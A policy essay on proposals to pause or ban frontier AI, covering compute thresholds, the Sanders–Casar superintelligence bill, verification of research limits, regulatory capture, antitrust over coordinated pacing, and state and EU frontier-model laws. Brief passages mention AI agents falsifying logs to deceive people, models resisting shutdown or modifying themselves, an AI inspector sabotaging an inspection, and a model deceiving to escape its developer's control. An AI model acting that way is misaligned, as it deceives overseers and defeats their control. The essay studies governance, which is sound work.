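Alternatively, a law could lower the threshold automatically every year. This would be simple, but the schedule would depend on a forecast. If legislators assumed a sixfold improvement each year and the true rate was threefold, the threshold would be one-eighth of the intended level after three years.

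Drafters also have to decide which computation to count. A developer may use a large model to generate data and train a small one on it. If the law counts only the operations that trained the small model, that model's total will look modest even though much of its ability came from the larger one. If the law counts everything that contributed, companies and inspectors will have to trace which other models were used to make each one.

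Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call the general problem "governance misspecification", a term adapted from AI safety research, where a badly specified goal can lead a system to do something its designers didn't want. A compute threshold is a substitute for what legislators care about, and a company can comply with it while defeating its purpose. Speed limits have the same weakness, but the speed at which a car becomes dangerous is fairly stable, while the compute needed to build a dangerous model falls by five-sixths every year.

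### Bans defined by what an AI system might do

Lawmakers could instead define what is banned by the outcome they fear. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define it as whatever might lead to human extinction. A law has to work before the harm happens, but officials can't apply a definition based only on the outcome until it is too late.

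This slightly overstates the problem, because a court could forbid a system on the basis of a prediction. But the law would then be a standard that is very hard to apply, because judges would have to use evidence that experts dispute to predict an event that has never happened.

The essay recommends clear thresholds for dangerous intermediate steps, and liability for any company that crosses one, regardless of intent. It uses nuclear treaties as the model because they ban concrete precursors. But AI has no quantity comparable to the ones nuclear inspectors use. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it can use that figure for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change and designs improve slowly.

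The Sanders–Casar bill uses a number to define the temporary pause, but its permanent ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do. According to Stan, the ban covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, used broader wording three weeks before they introduced it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models arguably meet that description. The later wording is narrower, but a court would still need a list of human tasks to decide whether a system was better at most of them. It would also have to choose whether to compare the system with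 an average person or an expert.

The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this part has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains that the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them.

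One of the six is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models the leading companies already have. Recent evidence supports that reading. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that two leading laboratories had disclosed that AI was increasingly building its own next version. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could dispute whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

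Hacking is another listed trait, and existing models such as Claude Mythos Preview plainly have it, as the sponsors themselves said of today's models.

Roll Call names three more traits: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Each would need further definition. A textbook gives a weapons designer some uplift, so a court would need to know how much is prohibited. OpenAI's agents deceived people by falsifying their logs, but a poker program also deceives people by bluffing. A system modifies its own functions when it rewrites its training code, which is alarming, but also when it saves a user's preferences, which is harmless.

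Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That can be true even if Reason is right, because most AI systems are much weaker than the newest frontier models. But a ban on possession goes well beyond a pause on training, since companies would have to stop running some of the models they already have. Some supporters may want that, if they think those models are too dangerous to keep. The sponsors' early summary suggests a less drastic aim, because it describes a federal agency that would supervise the removal of abilities such as hacking and resisting shutdown. The bill would be easier to judge if it were clear whether it would outlaw whole models or only require the removal of certain abilities.

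The severe penalties make precise wording more important. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and Reason notes that a reckless violation would be enough. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Prosecutors would also need tests to prove that a system had a listed trait, so a ban of this kind depends on the same immature science that Krueger gives as a reason to avoid testing rules.

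Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A narrower ban would be easier to explain, but drafters would still have to define self-improvement. Engineers at every frontier laboratory already use AI to write code, and the law would have to specify when that counts. The AI Futures Project's age limit would partly avoid this problem by keeping the newest models out of AI research for a fixed time. Inspectors would still have to recognise AI research, but they would not have to judge whether a model was improving itself.

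### Checking for forbidden research

A compute threshold becomes less effective as researchers find better algorithms, so a long halt would probably have to restrict research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions. Aaron Scher, who works at MIRI, uses the institute's draft treaty as his example but leaves open exactly which research a treaty should forbid.

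The biggest obstacle is that some research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips cost about $240,000, at around $30,000 each, and would make a cluster half the size of the smallest one MIRI's treaty would cover. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

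Other facts make the task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would need more chips to test its discoveries at scale, making it easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. Most of them would obey the law, and investors would avoid a field that could send them to prison. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level.

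A fall of that size would make a compute threshold last much longer, which is why supporters of a long halt care so much about research. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would take about 13 years instead of 15 months. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people still working could focus on the best ideas, and AI might do much of their work.

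Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, five of which help to prevent forbidden research more than to detect it. Different mechanisms suit different targets:

- **Secret projects:** Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best way to find these. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.
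- **Known laboratories:** Inspectors could use AI to review code and research documents, and station auditors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- **Known chips:** Inspectors could examine training runs on large clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would risk exposure if it tried to use the discovery on a large monitored cluster.

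Several of these methods have worked in other fields, but they may not work for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, but no country has ever done so. Software that restricts how people use their own music and films has a poor record, which is discouraging for plans to make chips run only approved models. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable, although Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

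The most serious threat is a secret data centre, especially once AI can do AI research. Until then, a secret project needs both chips and scarce human experts, any of whom might talk, but afterwards it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. This change would help inspectors in one way, because watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people closely.

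The methods also differ in how soon they could be used. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly easily, but monitoring what chips compute would first require a great deal of technical work. A government could also misuse some methods to surveil political opponents or legitimate scientists. Overall, Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions.

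How easily a treaty could be enforced depends largely on how blunt its rule is. If it banned all new training, inspectors might be able to detect violations from a chip's power use and memory traffic, without reading any code. If it banned only research that makes frontier models more capable, someone would have to judge the purpose of each experiment, and there could be thousands a day. Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule over case-by-case judgement when cases are that numerous, but nobody has yet written a rule that separates this research from other AI research.

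AI reviewers could make case-by-case judgement much cheaper, which would weaken the usual argument for a blunt rule. But inspectors would have to make sure that the AI reviewer saw all the code, that the laboratory had not tricked it, and that it was not trying to sabotage the inspection.

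## Who gains: rent-seeking and regulatory capture

Any limit on frontier AI would change how much money AI companies make, and some could make more. Economists use the word "rent" for income that a firm gets because of a government restriction. Rent-seeking means working to get that income instead of earning money by producing something. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or rule comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. Critics have accused AI companies of both, whether the companies asked for testing rules or a slower pace.

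### Why firms sometimes want regulation

In the 1950s, economists who measured the harm from monopolies found surprisingly little. One estimate put it at about 0.1 percent of American gross national product, according to *Gordon Tullock*, a biography on the economics site Econlib. Such estimates counted only the sales that high prices prevented. When customers still bought at the higher price, the extra money moved from buyers to sellers, so economists didn't treat it as a loss to the country.

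Tullock (1967), in *The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft*, argued that treating gains from monopolies and tariffs as mere transfers ignores the resources used to obtain them. Theft also only transfers property, but burglars spend time and buy tools, and their victims buy locks. Likewise, a company that spends $1 million lobbying for a restriction on its rivals uses up work that could have produced something useful.

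The economist Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974. She studied poor countries whose governments regulated much of the economy. She estimated that regulation in India created rents worth 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*. Firms competed for import licences by travelling to the capital, paying bribes, hiring officials' relatives and giving officials jobs when they retired. Some Turkish exporters shipped stones, dumped them overboard and collected the export subsidy, according to the same article.

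George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new major airline start since 1938. This benefited each existing airline a great deal, but cost each passenger too little money to make campaigning against it worthwhile.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how rules that benefit particular businesses find public support. Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. The two groups didn't need to cooperate, and politicians could please both while citing only the Baptists' moral reasons. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe are the obvious Baptists. Whether any company is a bootlegger depends on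 the rule, and a company could profit from a rule whether or not the danger is real.

### What a quota is worth

Suppose sellers can sell Q units of a product at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competing firms cut the price to 20 and sell 80 units. If the government caps sales at 60 units, the price rises to 40. Sellers then earn 20 above cost on each unit, a total rent of 1,200.

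The 20 units that nobody makes any more were worth between 20 and 40 each to buyers and cost 20 each to make, so society loses half of 20 × 20, or 200. The older studies would have reported only the 200. On Tullock's reasoning, firms might also spend up to 1,200 competing for the rent, so the total waste could reach 1,400.

| Cap on sales | Price | Rent to sellers | Loss to society, before lobbying |
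|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (no effect) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 0 | No sales | 0 | 3,200 |

Sellers do best with a cap of 40, the quantity a monopolist would choose. A total ban on sales gives them nothing, so an industry has much more reason to support a moderate limit than a ban.

James Buchanan and Tullock used similar reasoning in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) to explain why firms may prefer quantity limits to taxes. A tax of 20 on each unit would also raise the price to 40 and cut sales to 60, but the government would collect the 1,200. If officials instead divide a quota among the existing firms, the firms keep that money. Glaeser and Shleifer thought a quantity limit was often easier to police than a tax, but it can also reward the firms it restrains. A government can recover much of the rent by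 auctioning the quota.

The example also leaves out any harm to bystanders. If each of the 20 units the cap prevents would have caused more than 10 in damage, society is better off with the cap, even though sellers still collect their 1,200. A rent is a good reason to look closely at who is asking for a rule, but it doesn't make the rule bad.

### A pause on training is not a quota on sales

Most pause proposals restrict training and let companies keep selling the models they have. Sales could even rise. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest design, in which all compute serves customers, companies would have more computing power to sell than before, and prices would probably fall. Companies would gain, if at all, from being protected against rivals with better models. How much protection they got would depend on the rule:

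| Rule | The leading company | Companies close behind | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | Loses its lead | Can catch up | Can train up to the limit |
| Nobody may train at all | Keeps its lead at home | Stay behind | Cannot build their own models |
| Only licensed companies may train frontier models | Gains if licensed | Gain if licensed | Must first win a licence |

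A cap that applies only to frontier models is bad for the leading developer, because its rivals may keep training until they catch up, and customers can then choose among several similar models. If the cap is a compute threshold, though, a leader with better algorithms could keep part of its advantage, because it would get a stronger model from the same amount of compute.

A halt to all training would keep the companies in their current ranking and save them a great deal of money. To use invented figures, a company with $60 billion in annual revenue that spends $25 billion on serving customers and $30 billion on research and training makes a profit of $5 billion. Without the research and training, its profit would be $35 billion if prices held. But prices would probably fall, because every company would have spare compute to sell and foreign companies could keep improving their models.

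Investors might also dislike a halt, even if it raised this year's profit. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, when its annualized revenue was $47 billion. Investors who pay about 20 times a company's revenue expect it to grow a great deal, and for Anthropic that probably requires better models. A short halt might therefore suit a leading company, but a long one could destroy much of its value.

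Licensing is the case most like Stigler's airlines, because it can protect every company already in the market. If complying with a licence cost $30 million a year, that would be less than 0.05 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, but 30 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that several layers of the AI industry are already concentrated. They think governments should set competition rules in advance, because antitrust enforcement after the event is likely to be less effective. A government could add such rules to either a pause or a licensing system.

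Once a pause began, companies would lobby over when it should end. Under a cap on the frontier, the leader would want the cap lifted soon, while the companies behind would want time to catch up first. A full halt would reverse these interests, since the companies behind could overtake the leader only after training resumed. Chipmakers would probably want either kind of pause to end.

Companies would also lobby for exemptions. A pause law would most likely exempt safety research and national security. Kahn mentions an exemption for security models as an option under ordinary regulation, but thinks it is probably a bad idea. Such an exemption would be especially valuable during a pause, because a company allowed to train could learn from work that its rivals were forbidden to do. If an exemption were worth $10 billion, a company would have reason to spend up to $500 million to raise its chances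 of getting one by five percentage points.

### The antitrust dispute over coordinated pacing

Companies can also restrict competition without a government rule. In the quota example, rivals who agree to sell 60 units collect the same 1,200 as they would under an official cap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among AI companies to improve their products more slowly could fall under it.

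In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

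On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop. They rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They even treat talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan might be illegal.

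The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) concerned a professional body that forbade its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies could still argue that joint safety work is different from an agreement to slow down, but the precedent counts against the agreement itself.

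Federal officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson's personal view that companies asking for both new regulations and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Trump administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

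Law360 describes the industry's request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for safety conversations would be much narrower, letting companies compare test results but not agree on how quickly to release better models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

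Supporters of changing antitrust law worry that companies will avoid even harmless cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from collaborating. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare suggests that Congress create safe harbours, which protect specified conduct from liability. Congress could copy an existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

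For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts from across the political spectrum whether companies needed special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. For example, the Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and say whether it intends to challenge it. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance to a statute because agencies could withdraw outdated guidance more easily.

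Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room for safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests.

An AI cartel might not last even if it were legal. At the capped price in the quota example, a firm that secretly sells one more unit makes a profit of 20 on it, so every member is tempted to cheat. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that technology executives could resist competing, and writes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to join a cartel. If Meta kept improving its models while the others slowed down, it could take their customers.

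A pause imposed by law would avoid most of this dispute, because companies that obey a government order have not made an agreement with each other. Congress could therefore halt training with less legal difficulty than companies would face in agreeing to slow it. But antitrust law would do little to protect the public from a self-serving pause, since American courts generally let companies lobby together for legislation, even when their aim is to hurt competitors.

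### Companies that help to write their own rules

Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators desks inside each company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The government would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already uses. Anthropic could also abandon its own voluntary commitments when they got in its way.

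Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, he argues, they will eventually apply for a job at the company they are checking. If they earn the same, the money will come from funders who are also deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He considers bank supervisors a poor precedent because banks admit them only when the law requires it.

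Amodei does want governments to make evaluators compulsory for other frontier companies, so he isn't proposing to rely on the industry's goodwill forever. But Karpf's point about pay would still apply if the law required evaluators, unless the money came from an independent source, such as a levy that a public body collects and distributes. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

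Critics on the right make a broader charge. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He says an AI regulator would be like the DMV, the American motor vehicle office known for its queues. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that makers of generic drugs cannot get through it. It describes restrictions on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, as part of the scheme.

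In August 2026, Amodei replied on X that regulation can concentrate power or constrain companies, depending on what it contains. According to Kahn, Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, while others cover only the most advanced models. He also said he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks.

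The exemptions for small firms are a good answer to the claim that the rules would crush start-ups. They do less for a company growing fast enough to challenge the leaders, because it loses the exemption just as it starts to compete with them. The exemptions also don't solve a problem with open models. Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, so a regulator would have reason to be stricter with open models. That would help companies such as Anthropic that keep their models closed, even if nobody intended it.

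Kahn points out that safety rules rarely eliminate competition by themselves. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its safety rules, although large chains probably find those rules easier to follow than small owners do. Frontier AI has only a handful of competitors, so losing even one would matter more.

### Which kind of rule is easier to capture?

Supporters of blunt rules can argue that step-by-step regulation is also vulnerable to capture. Under a testing regime, officials must decide who may test models, which tests to run, what results are unacceptable and whether a fix is good enough. They must make most of these decisions again for each new model. A company can influence any of these decisions by supplying the experts or offering officials future jobs, and outsiders may never notice.

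The AI Futures Project makes this argument about its own proposals. It thinks a company could still bribe officials to ignore forbidden uses of compute, but that investigators would catch this more easily than a biased risk assessment. They can use records to show that a company trained models on chips the law required it to use for serving customers, while a biased risk estimate leaves no comparable evidence. A compute rule that applies equally to all frontier companies is also harder to turn against one of them.

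A pause has a real advantage in limiting rent-seeking, but only if it has few exceptions. The import restrictions Anne Krueger studied were also quantity limits, and firms still spent heavily competing for licences because officials decided who got them. A pause with no permits gives officials nothing to hand out. If it allows safety research, national security work or small experiments by approval, companies will compete for the approvals.

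A pause also concentrates lobbying on one decision, whether to end it. The stakes would be much higher than in a decision about a single test. An exit condition such as "broad scientific consensus" would leave officials to decide which scientists count, and a company could fund those likely to give the answer it wanted. But voters would probably notice a decision to resume training. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins on technical subjects the public ignores, but loses much of its advantage when people are paying attention. That favours a pause at first, though attention could fade if the pause lasted for years.

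Spreading enforcement among several bodies is another defence against capture. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that companies prefer new regulators because they are easier to control than old ones. She opposes a single federal AI agency, an antitrust exemption and a ban on state AI laws. She would strengthen existing law and add safety rules. State attorneys general and injured people could then sue even if companies had captured the federal regulator.

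Teachout also thinks investors would refuse to fund a product that exposed them to huge liability. This should help with ordinary accidents, if not with catastrophes. Her point about having several enforcers applies to blunt rules too. If Congress let only one federal agency enforce a pause, a president friendly to the industry could tell the agency to do nothing. The law would be harder to neglect if state officials could also sue to enforce it.

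### What interviews and spending records show

There is little direct evidence on how far AI companies have captured their regulators. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences governments. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These counts reflect experts' impressions and don't measure how often companies got what they wanted.

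The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Sacks, by contrast, fears rules so strict that they shut out competitors. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* is closer to the experts' concern. It describes an aggressive effort to present AI regulation as needless friction, and a growing reluctance to regulate in both the United States and the European Union.

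*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Time, 2023) reported that OpenAI had privately asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. Altman was publicly calling for global AI regulation at the time. A company can favour regulation in general and still lobby to weaken the duties that would bind it, and this lobbying is easier when a law contains many separate duties.

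Lobbying on AI has grown quickly in the United States. According to disclosures compiled by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, 458 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 did in 2024. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Both companies still spent far less than Meta, whose federal lobbying totalled $24 million in 2024.

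Election spending is much larger:

- **Leading the Future** said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national policy in place of varied state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law.
- **Meta** had committed $65 million to state elections by February 2026, to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.
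- **Anthropic** gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These figures don't fit the simplest version of either story. OpenAI's president and Meta have funded candidates who oppose many safety rules or want lighter ones, whereas one would expect all the leading companies to fund supporters of such rules if the rules mainly benefited them. Anthropic's spending is consistent with both a sincere concern about safety and a wish to impose costs on rivals, so it can't settle which motive is stronger. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many young companies, so Stigler's theory would predict its opposition if strict rules keep newcomers out.

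None of these groups was set up to campaign for a pause. Leading the Future raised more than 200 times as much in one year as PauseAI had spent since 2023. So far, the leading AI companies have not spent money as if they believed a pause would enrich them.

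## How the two approaches have fared in AI law since 2023

Since 2023, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws that bind developers of frontier models. No legislature has enacted a pause. The state laws passed largely because legislators or governors removed the power to stop a dangerous model, the provision that most resembled a pause. Congress has passed neither kind of measure.

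### Three state laws and a veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess a model's risks and put safeguards in place before releasing it, and outside auditors would have checked their work. It would also have forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he thought that a bill based on models' size and cost could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

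Wiener then introduced a milder bill, SB 53. He added its main disclosure rules in July 2025, Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in danger. They may not punish employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't let the state block a model.

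New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to model it on SB 53, remove the prohibition and make the fines much smaller.

Illinois then went further with SB 315. The law follows the California and New York laws in most respects, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to a timeline from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

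Before the near-unanimous votes, legislators amended the bill to answer concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5. The amendments specified who could carry out an audit and how auditors must protect trade secrets, ruled out lawsuits by private citizens, and postponed the starting date. Whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, but the audits and published safety plans don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

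### The European Union's longer route

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, without rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them partway through. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving such models to self-regulation, but the final law kept binding duties, with the heaviest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

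Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act goes further than the American state laws because it lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This makes it the clearest example of an incremental law that still lets a regulator stop a model.

Other parts of the Act have been delayed. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states accepted later dates. Most of these rules now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The postponement left the frontier-model duties in place.

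| Law | Time from proposal to first duties | What negotiators removed or weakened | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 6 months from the disclosure text | Outside audits, planned for 2030 | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 22 months | The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; fines of up to $30 million | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 7 months from passage, and 19 months for audits | Private lawsuits; an earlier start for audits | $3 million |
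| EU AI Act | 52 months for frontier models | The heavier duties for models below the threshold | 3% of worldwide revenue |

The American fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 24 minutes. The maximum European fine for a company of that size would be nearly $2 billion.

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states' laws have still, in effect, set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models there as everywhere else. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is close to Amodei's reasoning about disclosure, and it helps explain why these laws could attract conservatives as well as safety advocates.

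So incremental regulation has a good record of adoption, but mostly for its weakest measures. Krueger argued that a serious testing rule must include a power to stop, but supporters in California and New York had to give up that power. The record shows that disclosure rules are easy to pass, but not that stronger incremental rules are.

### The attempt to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This was the bluntest AI measure to reach a vote in Congress, and it would have halted regulation rather than AI development. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) reports that hundreds of businesses backed the bar through a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, while a growing group of legislators and attorneys general from both parties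 opposed it.

The bar was easy to write, but it united opponents who otherwise had little in common, because it threatened state laws on child safety, faked images, the imitation of musicians' voices and catastrophic risk. Senators tried to save it by shortening it from ten years to five, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the bar from the bill.

Supporters of a single national policy have asked for less each time since. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three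 years. The Institute for Law & AI (2026) reports that Trahan agreed to support the bill because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities.

The draft offered federal disclosure and audits in exchange, but this didn't satisfy either side. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter". Some of the federal duties were also weaker than the states'. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft would not have required companies to report a model that used deception to escape its developer's control, though the state laws do.

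Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill would override state law on only three functions and give the government an emergency power over dangerous models. By December, none of the leading bills would override stronger state laws.

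The defeat of the bar on state AI laws is a warning for people who want a pause, even though the bar would have limited regulation. When a rule has few exceptions, all the groups it hurts have reason to oppose it, and together they can defeat it. A pause on frontier training would directly affect fewer people than the bar would have, but those affected would include some of the richest companies in the world.

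### Local halts on data centres

The only AI-related moratoriums that governments have adopted are halts on building data centres. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre proposals for a year, and other American towns and counties have done the same. A national total is hard to establish because each local authority acts under its own planning rules and many of the halts expire within months.

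These moratoria are much easier to adopt than a pause on training. A handful of councillors can pass one under powers they already have. Residents' concerns are tangible, such as electricity bills, water and noise, and don't require an opinion on superintelligence. The council also knows how the halt should end, since it usually wants time to write new planning rules.

A statewide halt is harder to enact. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills, who had wanted an exemption for one project, vetoed it.

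Local moratoria show that American politicians are willing to use a blunt measure against the AI industry when the industry burdens their own voters. They are little evidence of whether Congress would stop training, because a company that can't build in one county can build in the next and go on training models in the data centres it already has.

### September 2026

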